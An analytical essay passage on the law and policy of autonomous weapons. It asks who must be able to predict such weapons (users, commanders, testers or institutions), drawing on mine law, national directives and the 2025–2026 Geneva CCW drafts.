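There is no agreement on how reliable the weapon must be. Sparrow describes three possible standards without choosing between them: as good as soldiers actually are, as good as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or close to perfect. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that current technology can't understand contextual signals as a human does, and that the risk of misidentification is incredibly high. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to critics who make this objection, and argues that today's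 autonomous weapons, despite their "very real limitations", are a step towards less brutal wars. The disagreement depends partly on which weapon one has in mind. Sparrow sees little need for a weapon to recognise surrender if it strikes soon after a person has looked at the target. He worries mainly about a weapon that roams for hours and chooses among targets that nobody has checked.

### What mine law suggests about warnings

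Civilians need to predict where a weapon is dangerous, for how long, and what might make it mistake them for a target. States have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a century with mines, which also attack without anyone choosing the victim.

Under the 1907 Hague Convention VIII, a state that lays anchored contact mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If it stops watching the mines, it must notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning.

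Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, applies mainly to mines on land. It requires effective advance warning of any mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". States must also record where they lay mines, and must fence, mark and guard fields of anti-personnel mines that don't destroy themselves.

Under these rules, people learn where the danger is but not how the fuze works. The minelayer gives up fairly little, because an enemy who obeys the notice stays out of the minefield, which is often what the minelayer wanted. A similar notice for a loitering weapon could give the area, the hours and the general class of target: "Armed drones will attack military vehicles on this road between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m." The notice would help a force that wants to close the road, but it would ruin an ambush on a column, and the exception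 for circumstances would probably apply to the ambush.

Warnings about the weapon's errors are harder to publish, but civilians and the enemy mostly need to know about different errors. A farmer needs to know what the weapon attacks by mistake, while an enemy driver needs to know what it misses. Suppose a seeker attacks 15% of covered tractors and misses 40% of tanks under a certain netting. Telling farmers to uncover their tractors would reveal that the seeker attacks covered vehicles by mistake, but not that the netting helps hide tanks. The enemy could respond by putting tarpaulins over wrecks, but would need about seven covered wrecks on average to attract one attack. This would put the weapon's owner at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than telling tank crews which netting to use.

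The separation isn't perfect. If a weapon spares vehicles with a certain marking, the enemy has a reason to paint that marking on its trucks. The enemy may also learn something about how a network recognises tanks from its mistakes about tractors. When deciding whether to issue a warning, an owner should consider what the enemy probably knows already. After a few months of fighting, the enemy may have discovered the netting by experiment, as the Marines discovered their disguises in a day. Keeping the failure secret after that mostly misleads the owner's own operators.

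A notice can also fail to reach the people it concerns, or reach people who are too old, ill or poor to leave. Both groups remain civilians, and the commander still has to count them when forecasting the harm from the attack.

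## Whom do current rules and policies require to understand the weapon?

Current rules and policies on autonomous weapons mostly concern people on the weapon's own side, especially the operators and commanders who use it and the officials who test and approve it. They rarely address what enemy soldiers or civilians can predict. The rules differ on which people on the weapon's own side must understand it, what they must understand and when, and how strict the requirement is.

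### National and allied policies

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers have to show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. Training has to teach operators and commanders what the autonomous functions can and can't do, and the controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. If the weapon's behaviour changes after testing, for instance because it keeps learning, testers have to check it again.

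The directive therefore gives duties to several observers, but it doesn't specify how accurately any of them must be able to predict what the weapon will do. The department's 2024 testing manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, but it doesn't set a minimum standard either.

Britain's JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI, puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. One requires "relevant individuals" to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. The ministry expects the level of understanding to vary with the role. One person may need only a general idea of the system's limits, while another has to know when not to use it and how it tends to fail. Someone on each project still has to decide who the relevant individuals are.

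NATO's principles for AI (2021) commit the allies to applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", without naming who should understand them. A system that only its engineers understood might meet that wording. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is more specific but not legally binding. It calls for personnel who use military AI or approve its use to have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations.

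Most of these policies require people to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, which is easier to teach than predicting what it will do. In the strategy-game experiment, the players who could describe the agent better weren't reliably better at predicting its behavior. An army could put every operator through a good course and comply with all four policies, and its operators could still be bad at predicting what the system will do.

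### The lawyer who reviews the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who review the weapon have to make this forecast long before any attack, relying on what designers and testers give them. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use, and can't know where a commander will use it years later. They might approve the seeker that fails in snow for clear weather only, but that restriction protects people only if the commander is told about it.

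Learned systems make it harder to decide when a review is out of date, a problem states have discussed in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The December 2025 draft from those talks, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a further review of any change with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Delegates disagreed about this idea in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcripts, which are not official records. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate argues that such reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon, while Russia's calls the paragraph superfluous because an ordinary legal review already covers changes. In another transcript, Britain's delegate asks for a test of "material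 impact", a standard more familiar to reviewers.

Neither adjective settles the hard cases. An update that cuts a seeker's errors from 20 in 1,000 encounters to 10 could still need a new legal review, because all ten could be errors the old version didn't make, and all could involve ambulances. The reviewer would need a list of the new errors to know whether the change was material.

Article 36 also doesn't bind every state. Türkiye, which hasn't joined the protocol, told the Geneva meeting that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some that joined it have none.

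### "Predictable" in the Geneva drafts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a paragraph that nearly all the others wanted.

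The word "predictable" was added to the drafts and later removed twice. An early version, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* quotes, required that the weapons' effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The December 2025 draft dropped all four adjectives and instead said that states should ensure that effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled by those responsible for their use". Under this wording, the user is the one who should be able to anticipate the effects. The same draft also prohibited using a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances, without specifying by whom.

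The draft would have made the weapon easier for its user to predict by restricting it. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A commander can rely on the last limit even when the error rate is unknown, because a weapon that may attack only twice can't make more than two mistaken attacks. The chair later proposed leaving out the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross all asked him to reconsider. Another measure would have stopped a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Without such a rule, the weapon in the field could come to behave differently from the one the testers measured.

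Under a separate paragraph, states should ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by" conducting tests and by training the chain of command and operators. The word "by" introduces methods here, and the sentence doesn't specify who must understand the weapon. One could reasonably infer that it is the people who receive the training. But a state could run excellent tests, hold a short course, and claim to have followed the paragraph, regardless of what its operators had learned.

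A July 2026 draft brought back the four adjectives. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also required traceability and explainability. This is predictability in the ICRC's narrow sense, a requirement that even a landmine would meet. In August the chair proposed that the weapon's *effects* should be predictable too, which is the broad sense.

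He also removed "adequate" because delegations found it ambiguous. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" back, and Britain asked for "sufficiently". They had a good case, since no weapon is predictable without qualification. But "adequately" is useful only if readers know what the prediction has to be adequate for. Australia's delegate said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and keep its functioning and effects within the law. Britain's delegate wanted outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on the system's development and use, a group that would include officials who may never come near an attack.

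The drafts' rules on testing also changed. The chair deleted "realistic" before "simulations", partly to avoid arguments about what counts as realistic, and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored. Utrecht University's delegate objected to the deletion of "variable" before "environments", because states could then test a weapon in a few conditions unlike those in which they would use it. Ukraine's delegate said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain's delegate replied, in effect, that a state might be able to establish a weapon's performance in some other way. The dispute is about how many of a weapon's operating conditions somebody has to investigate before anyone relies on it.

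The UN's disarmament office dates a revised draft to 3 September (UNODA, 2026). That draft kept only part of the list. In the UN transcript of the first reactions, Peru's delegate welcomes the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile's regrets that explainability had been dropped. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains none of the four requirements.

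The remaining text is weaker and less specific. In den Bosch presented the report the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the weapons' "use and anticipated effects" in different circumstances "can be understood". The phrase, at least as he gave it, doesn't specify who must understand them. The ban on using weapons whose effects can't be anticipated and limited, paragraph 32 in the July draft, probably survived in some form. On the last day, a few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye listed a paragraph 32 among those worded as "must".

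### Who objected

Russia is the best-documented opponent of the four adjectives. When they appeared in the early draft, Russia proposed deleting the whole paragraph because they were not legal categories. On 2 September 2026 its delegate said it was still unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant and how anyone would apply them. He said Russia would work on definitions but couldn't easily agree to the words without them.

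He had a point, since Britain, which was willing to keep most of the list, also said that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning. Even the terms' defenders used them differently. Pakistan's delegate treated traceability as something investigators need in order to hold individuals accountable, while Britain's said it generally means reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not tracing a decision to a responsible person. Pakistan's delegate used reliability to mean that a system consistently behaves as anticipated, which would also be true of a seeker that fails every time in fog.

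Still, states could have fixed this by defining the terms, and definitions probably would not have satisfied Russia. The week after the group adopted its report, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions on these weapons.

The United States also opposed the early paragraph. In September 2026 its delegate called paragraph 32 unclear and said it duplicated another paragraph, which required compliance with existing law. The delegate said the United States could "work with the concepts of limiting and anticipating" but wouldn't support a new prohibition on what existing prohibitions already cover.

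None of this proves who removed the adjectives on the last night. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but doesn't attribute this deletion to either. Austria's delegate later complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but didn't name them.

The deletion may have done less harm than its critics fear. Two days before the talks ended, Utrecht University's delegate, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that predictability is an "implicit operational necessity" of the law on precautions and proportionality. She thought the drafts already expressed it wherever they required people to anticipate effects, and that spreading the substance through the text would work better than collecting labels in one paragraph. Her argument is persuasive for predictability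 but less so for traceability, which she called the least represented of the four. She proposed that states keep operational logs so that someone could reconstruct what a weapon had done.

### How long a forecast has to last

A commander's forecast of an attack may be correct at six o'clock and wrong by nine because a football match has ended and filled the road with cars. The delegations disagreed about whether a judgement made before launch is enough.

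The chair's August proposal let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that the attack will comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate saw a loophole, because a state could meet the whole requirement by making that determination in good faith before launch, regardless of its ability to constrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation.

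In the United Nations transcript of that debate, Singapore's delegate objects that this seems to require constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. He also wants the text to keep referring to "anticipated" effects, because the legal standard is prospective and "not of perfect prediction".

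Norway's delegate read the Irish wording more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. This reading seems right, and it deals with the air-defence case, where nobody could make a fresh judgement in the seconds available. It would have more effect on a weapon that loiters for hours. The user would need a way to call the weapon back when the road filled up, or would have to set a search period short enough for the first forecast to stay accurate.

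Israel's delegate wanted to drop the human determination, arguing that IHL requires a lawful result but no particular way of reaching it. People could exercise their judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters and the planning of the mission. On that view, designers and planners could do much of the forecasting, leaving little to whoever launches the weapon. Canada suggested a milder change, referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate.

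### The texts side by side

| Text | Who must foresee or understand | What | When | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Testers, commanders and operators | That the weapon works as anticipated; its capabilities and limitations | Before fielding and in training, with new tests after changes | Binding inside the department |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals", according to role | The system and its outputs | From design to use | Ministry policy |
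| NATO principles (2021) | Nobody named | AI applications in general | Throughout the system's life | Political commitment |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Personnel who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations | In training, before use | Not binding |
| Article 36 (1977) | The state, through its legal reviewers | Whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use | During study, development, acquisition or adoption | Binding on parties to the protocol |
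| Geneva draft, December 2025 | "Those responsible for their use"; trained commanders and operators | Effects; capabilities and limitations | Before and during use | Mostly "should", with a ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects |
| Geneva draft, July 2026 | Nobody named for the four adjectives | How the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets | Throughout the weapon's life | A draft requirement, later removed |
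| Geneva final report, September 2026 | Nobody named in the chair's summary | Use and anticipated effects | Throughout the weapon's life | Consensus report that creates no treaty duty |

The firmest international duty in the table falls on the observer who is furthest from the attack. A legal reviewer must make a forecast by treaty, while the duties to train operators come from national policy or from texts that bind nobody. (Commanders do have a treaty duty to take precautions under Article 57, but it applies to attacks with any weapon and doesn't mention training or test data.)

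These texts hardly treat designers as people who must understand the weapon. The directive regulates what they build, and the Political Declaration calls for defence personnel to be able to audit designers' methods and data, but none of the texts clearly obliges a designer to forecast the weapon's failures and pass the forecast on. None of them gives a figure for acceptable error either. "Appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient" leave that judgment to whoever applies the text, which is sensible for rules that have to cover both a sea mine and a drone swarm. But two armies could then follow the same rule, issue the same weapon, and expect very different things of their operators.

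### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position described these as weapons designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. That definition doesn't specify which people. The ICRC's delegate in Geneva came closer, arguing that existing law requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in a specific attack.

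If the ban depends on the user, it could cover a weapon in one unit but not in another. In the snow example, a unit that had only the average error rate might be using an unpredictable weapon whenever it snowed, while a unit with the full error table would not. The words "designed or used" allow for this, because they cover both a weapon whose behavior no user could forecast and a forecastable weapon used by people who lack the information to forecast it.

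In August 2026 the ICRC treated paragraph 32 and the paragraph with the four adjectives as together implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and it didn't ask for a separate clause on unpredictable weapons. The final report removed the paragraph with the four adjectives. The ICRC did ask for added text that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

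This last restriction would also make forecasting easier. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A commander who released a weapon against buses would have to predict how people would be using each one hours later. A tank's status is much less likely to change while the weapon is searching.

Opponents reply that existing law is enough. Israel's delegate said so directly, and the American complaint about duplication rests on a similar view. Their best evidence is that the ICRC itself describes paragraph 32 as reflecting an existing prohibition. If a commander who can't limit a weapon's effects is already breaking the law, a second ban adds little, and lawyers may spend years arguing about whether its different wording changes the meaning.

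The argument is weaker against duties to test weapons and train people. Commanders are expected to foresee civilian harm under existing law, but the law doesn't specify who must measure a weapon's error rate or teach its operator how snow affects it. Pakistan's delegate described the paragraphs on reviews, testing and accountability as the way a state becomes able to make the judgement the law requires. Austria's delegate added that without common rules, states would develop a "myriad" of national interpretations. States can test and train without a treaty, as the American directive shows, but a national policy doesn't oblige any other country to do the same.

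### The Review Conference

Before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, 76 states had said they wanted to begin negotiating a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but a majority could not decide the matter. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye had formally stated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

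Anews reports that the conference compromised by giving a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

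The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to begin negotiating a binding treaty immediately. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The experts now have time to restore "predictable" to the text, define it and specify who must be able to predict, but they will have to persuade the governments that objected to the word last time.

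## Whose predictability should a requirement target?

A rule that autonomous weapons must be predictable has to specify who must be able to predict them. This could be the person who launches the weapon, the commander, the designers and testers, or the armed forces as a whole. A rule could also set a different standard for each observer, or ignore predictability and judge weapons only by their results. Four hypothetical weapons show where these options differ.

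In the manufacturer's own trials, the first weapon attacked parked buses in 30 of 200 encounters, or 15%. The company left this result out of everything it gave the buyer.

The second is a loitering drone whose maker went out of business and left no manual or test report. One crew has flown drones of this model for 1,000 hours, with a second drone filming, and has seen them pass 400 civilian vehicles without attacking any. If those encounters were independent, the crew can be 95% confident that the drones would attack fewer than about 0.75% of the civilian vehicles they pass in similar conditions.

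The third weapon's seeker picks the wrong object in 3% of its attacks in every condition tested. Nobody, including the designer, can tell beforehand which attacks will go wrong. Over 200 attacks, the chance that between 2 and 11 will go wrong is about 97%, but the best forecast for the next attack is always a 3% chance of error.

The fourth weapon carries a monitoring program, trained on test results, that cancels an attack when it predicts that the seeker is about to make a mistake. In trials, the seeker picked the wrong object in 50 of 1,000 attempted attacks. The monitor cancelled 45 of those 50, along with 95 correct attacks, which left 5 errors in 860 attacks, or 0.6%. People who watched the same recordings did no better than chance at spotting the errors.

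### The person who launches the weapon

The campaign group Article 36 defends a rule about users in its podcast. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Predictability & understanding technology*, argue that people can't make decent legal judgements about a weapon if they can't predict how it will operate. With a step about timing added, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever launches a weapon must judge what it will do in a particular place over a particular period.
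2. That judgement requires knowledge of both the situation and how the weapon responds to it.
3. The user is the last person who knows the situation and can still decide not to launch.
4. So the user must be able to forecast what the weapon will do.

The group also wants users to be able to explain, before launch, which external conditions will make the weapon use force, including which unintended objects fit the target profile. Users needn't understand the code. Moyes compares the test to European data protection law, which he says gives people a right to a meaningful explanation of automated decisions about them. He thinks it plainly unacceptable for a weapon to change its target profile after launch, and he doubts that some learned profiles are acceptable. A user who can only say that the weapon attacks "things that look like tanks" hasn't explained what will trigger it.

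A user rule is compatible with soldiers' long use of weapons whose behaviour they couldn't work out for themselves. An artillery firing table lists how high to point the gun for each distance, with corrections for wind and temperature. Few gunners could derive the table, and nobody thinks this makes their guns unlawful, but a gunner who reads it correctly can forecast where the shell will land. The example therefore counts only against a stricter rule that users must understand where their forecasts come from. A gunner still can't tell whether the table is wrong, though. The user of the weapon with the bus fault has the same problem and would, in good faith, leave the buses out of a description of the target profile.

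The crew without documents passes easily, as long as it stays in conditions it knows. The 3% seeker shows that forecasting and explaining are separate demands. A user who knows the 3% rate can forecast the weapon's errors as well as anyone can, but can't describe what triggers them, so Article 36 might want to prohibit the weapon. The monitored weapon raises the same problem. The experiment with Vicki, a question-answering network, favors the forecasting version, because people learned to predict Vicki's behavior from examples without an explanation of how it worked. But a user who knows what triggers a weapon can forecast how it will respond to an object that nobody has tested.

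### The commander

The case for requiring that autonomous weapons be predictable to commanders is that the law already makes those who plan or decide on an attack weigh its expected civilian harm against its value, and they can't weigh harm they can't forecast. Commanders can also postpone the attack or choose another weapon, which operators under orders often can't.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *Meaningful Human Command* with Devitt's, would give commanders an even larger role. They want armies to treat an autonomous system somewhat like a subordinate, who receives the commander's intent and limits and works out the rest. They argue that direct control fails when the enemy jams the radio link and wastes the machine's speed even when the link works. If commanders don't steer the weapon, their forecast before launch matters more. But a human subordinate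 shares training and experience with the commander, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that the resulting mutual trust probably doesn't apply to machines.

The obvious weakness is that commanders depend on what others tell them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that users will never know these systems as well as developers do. They answer that commanders can refuse to deploy a system, and ought to if they don't know what mistakes it might make and how severe those could be. A commander who knows a little should limit where and for how long the system is used accordingly.

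Wood and Rebera allow an exception because they think a commander's capacity for judgement can run out. They imagine a commander who can handle the current threats but expects to be overloaded if the enemy opens another front. If she has no spare staff and no simpler system that would help, she might let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or let it intercept only incoming missiles and drones. This is sensible for missile defence but risky as a general exception, because a commander who is close to exhaustion is badly placed to judge how exhausted she is. Wood and Rebera think no rule or measurement could replace her self-knowledge, which makes it hard for anyone else to check whether she used the exception properly.

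Refusing works when the commander can see that information is missing. It doesn't work for the bus fault, because the data sheet looks complete. For the drone without documents, the commander has no basis for a forecast until the crew reports what it has seen. That report can be short, for example that the drone encountered 400 civilian vehicles in this sector during these months and attacked none of them. The 3% seeker suits a commander well, because calculating expected harm requires a rate. The monitored weapon also passes if the commander knows the 0.6% rate and how often the monitor cancels good attacks.

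### Designers and testers

A requirement that nobody can check is hard to enforce. Checking forecasts takes many trials, which designers and testers run. This suggests that a weapon should need a certificate from them, whatever its users know. Missy Cummings's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019) presents certification as the alternative to control in its subtitle.

Testers don't know where and when someone will use the weapon. They also can't try everything, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in a learned model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output. Colijn and Podar doubt that better evaluations will solve the problem, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Software that plans its own tasks is even harder to test. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military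 Command and Control* (2026), it challenges the assumptions that inputs can be specified, behaviour is repeatable and evidence stays up to date, among other assumptions of testing.

Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate may be limited to stated conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that a weapon's unreliability or unpredictability affects how, when and where armies may use it but doesn't justify a blanket conclusion. This is a good reply, but it means certification is not enough, because somebody in the field must still judge whether the certificate covers the current conditions.

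The undisclosed bus fault is a serious problem for this rule. The designer can forecast the fault very well, so the weapon passes if the requirement targets the designer's forecasts. An independent tester might miss the fault. If one encounter in 50 involves a parked bus, 300 test encounters would include about six, and there is a 38% chance that the weapon attacks none of them (0.85^6).

The rule also rejects the drone without documents, although its crew may predict it better than many designers predict their products. To fix this, the army could have testers measure the drone's behavior or score the crew's forecasts on recordings. The 3% seeker and the monitored weapon pass because trials have established their error rates.

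### The armed forces as a whole

No single observer has all the knowledge needed for a good forecast. One could therefore require the state to ensure that somebody knows each relevant fact, and that this knowledge reaches whoever decides on the attack in time to affect the decision. Some governments already think about control in a similar way. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that some states link control to direct human involvement in operating the weapon, while others point to how a state distributes control over military force. RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise argues in *Trust in AI* that good data and interpretable software can't secure trust in military AI unless armies also change their organisation, command structures and training.

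Critics worry that responsibility will spread until nobody holds it. Suppose a warning has to pass through five offices, and each has a 95% chance of passing it on. The warning then has a 23% chance of getting lost (1 − 0.95^5), although every office can truthfully call itself reliable. Hepworth and colleagues reply to such worries that human decisions always lead up to a weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. They are right that people made each decision, but that doesn't show that any of them knew enough to deserve the blame.

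A better reply is to make one official answerable for the whole chain, with the power to withhold the weapon if a link is missing. Without that power, a bureaucracy can always designate somebody to "carry the can", but Moyes sees an unacceptable tension in holding a person accountable for a system they don't understand. The official wouldn't need to understand the network, only to know whether the required forecasts exist and have arrived.

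The weapon with the bus fault fails this rule if the institution includes the company. If it includes only the armed forces, they could say that none of their members knew about the fault. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, suggest a contract that keeps a product closed to the market but lets trusted government partners audit it. Both work on military data science in the Netherlands, so they see the problem from the buyer's side. They add that the military needs its own experts to assess what the company shows during an audit.

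The drone without documents passes while its crew flies it, if their commander knows what they know. It stops passing when a new crew takes over, unless someone has written that knowledge down. The 3% seeker and the monitored weapon pass if the commander is told their error rates. For the monitored weapon, someone must also be responsible for checking that the monitor still works.

### A separate duty for each observer

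Each observer needs to forecast something different, so a single standard will be too strict for some and too lax for others. A layered rule could require the designer to look for failures and disclose them, and the tester to measure how often they happen. The commander would have to forecast the total harm, and the operator to recognise conditions that the tests didn't cover. Wood and Rebera describe a similar difference inside an army. A senior commander may decide to field an opaque system based on a general understanding of it, but a unit's leader needs to know which members of the team can handle it best.

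Unlike the previous rule, this one requires every observer to meet their own standard, even if somebody else could make up for the shortfall. An army that inherits the undocumented drone would have to ground it until somebody had tested it, even though the crew can already predict it well. The rule would burden poorer armed forces most, since they often depend on equipment and digital services that they neither built nor control.

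The duties may also leave gaps between them. Suppose the enemy starts painting its trucks in a new pattern. The designer has disclosed every known failure, the tester has measured all the listed conditions, and the operator's card doesn't mention paint. Everyone has done their duty, yet nobody can forecast what the weapon will do. The army could close the gap by treating any condition missing from the card as untested. But in a war that changes weekly, operators would often be unable to use the weapon, or would stop reporting what they see.

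Under the layered rule, the weapon with the bus fault fails, and the manufacturer is in breach. The 3% seeker passes. The monitored weapon also passes if its operators know the conditions in which nobody has tested the monitor.

### Results without predictability

The last answer is that perhaps regulators should limit the harm itself and leave predictability out. The rules are meant to prevent unlawful and terrible harm, and a weapon's predictability does not determine whether it causes such harm.

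Kate Devitt, who proposed the advance control directive and now publishes as S. Kate Conroy, has given reasons to doubt that predictability deserves so much attention. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) points out that what counts as predictable enough probably depends on who is deciding and on their military objectives. She also thinks focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. She says that some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts were arguably planned and carried out meticulously by people, and that the AI "did exactly as asked".

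Conroy's second reason shows that predictability isn't enough, because a commander who intends to destroy a neighbourhood would welcome a weapon that does so predictably. Predictability could still help prevent harm that nobody intends, such as the attacks on parked buses. Conroy gives no figures or cases to show how much harm is intended and how much is not. She also doesn't support a rule about results alone, since she says commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for deploying it. She wants better weapons reviews, tests built around IHL and better information about civilians.

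In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) is sceptical of the related requirement that military AI should explain itself. He thinks explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. If a weapon is out of contact, nobody can read its explanations during the attack. A list of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use before an attack, and a shorter one could omit the factor that matters. Even when an operator is watching, the explanation may mislead. Wood cites an image classifier that produced almost the same heat map to explain why a picture showed a Siberian husky and why it showed a transverse flute.

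Wood still wants the weapon to be predictable, but to a person who knows it well. A combat dog's handler can predict it better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. One means Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood stops him. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is "faster and more frantic", but the stranger wouldn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

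The comparison supports the crew with 1,000 hours, but it has limits. Unlike Buddy, a weapon can change overnight with a software update. A loitering weapon also usually destroys itself in its first attack, so handlers can get to know only the model and software version, not an individual weapon. Handlers may also overrate their ability to predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as how far users *feel* able to predict a system, so a confident crew would score highly even if its forecasts were poor. An army should therefore test a handler's forecasts before relying on them.

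A good record might not be enough for soldiers to trust an autonomous weapon. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) identify a kind of trust that depends only on predictability or reliability and suits ordinary equipment. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this thin trust and say that it works only in known contexts. Soldiers need thick trust in each other, which means knowing *why* a comrade will act, because battle produces situations that training didn't cover. A weapon that makes its own plans fits neither kind. It can do something new even in a familiar place, and it has no human beliefs or desires that would help a soldier guess what it will do. Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers may trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is.

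Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which an army could combine: a specialised handler, training the weapon together with its unit, and a new way of developing and buying weapons so that everyone involved understands them. Wood also recommends handlers, but he relies mainly on familiarity with the weapon, whereas Roff and Danks want soldiers to learn the reasons for its behaviour. The disagreement matters less for a seeker that only picks out vehicles, because Roff and Danks were discussing machines that adapt to new contexts and make broad plans. Thin trust may be adequate for such a seeker in tested conditions.

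A rule based on results also needs a definition of good results. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a weapon that reliably hits its targets with one that strikes less reliably because its safeguards restrain it near civilians. A regulator who counted hits would prefer the first, though the second might be more ethical.

Results also take time to reveal a fault. If one encounter in 50 involves a parked bus, the faulty weapon attacks a bus in 0.3% of all encounters, so there is a 74% chance that it won't have attacked one after 100 encounters. Supporters of a results rule could count trials as results, so that regulators needn't wait for people to be harmed. But using trials to approve a weapon means predicting from them how it will behave in war, so the weapon must still be predictable to testers.

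### The verdicts together

The table assumes that everyone has found the 3% and 0.6% error rates acceptable for the attack in question.

| Whose predictability counts | Bus fault known only to the maker | Experienced crew, no documents | 3% errors, none foreseeable singly | Software forecasts errors, people can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User at launch | Fails near buses, but the user can't tell | Passes in familiar conditions | Passes, unless the user must explain what triggers the errors | Passes if the user knows the combined rate, with the same exception |
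| Commander | Fails near buses, but the commander can't tell | Fails until the crew reports | Passes | Passes if the commander knows the combined rate |
| Designer and tester | Passes if the designer's knowledge counts | Fails until somebody tests it | Passes | Passes |
| Armed forces as a whole | Fails, if the company counts as part of the chain | Passes for this crew and its commander | Passes if the rate reaches the commander | Passes if somebody also checks the monitor |
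| Each observer separately | Fails, with the maker in breach | Fails until somebody tests it | Passes | Passes if operators know the monitor's limits |
| Nobody (results only) | Passes until it hits a bus | Passes | Passes | Passes |

For the monitored weapon, people can forecast the combined error rate of seeker and monitor, but not individual errors. The same is true of the seeker with a 3% error rate. Because the seeker and monitor learned from similar data, new camouflage might fool both at once, and the combined rate of 0.6% would no longer hold.

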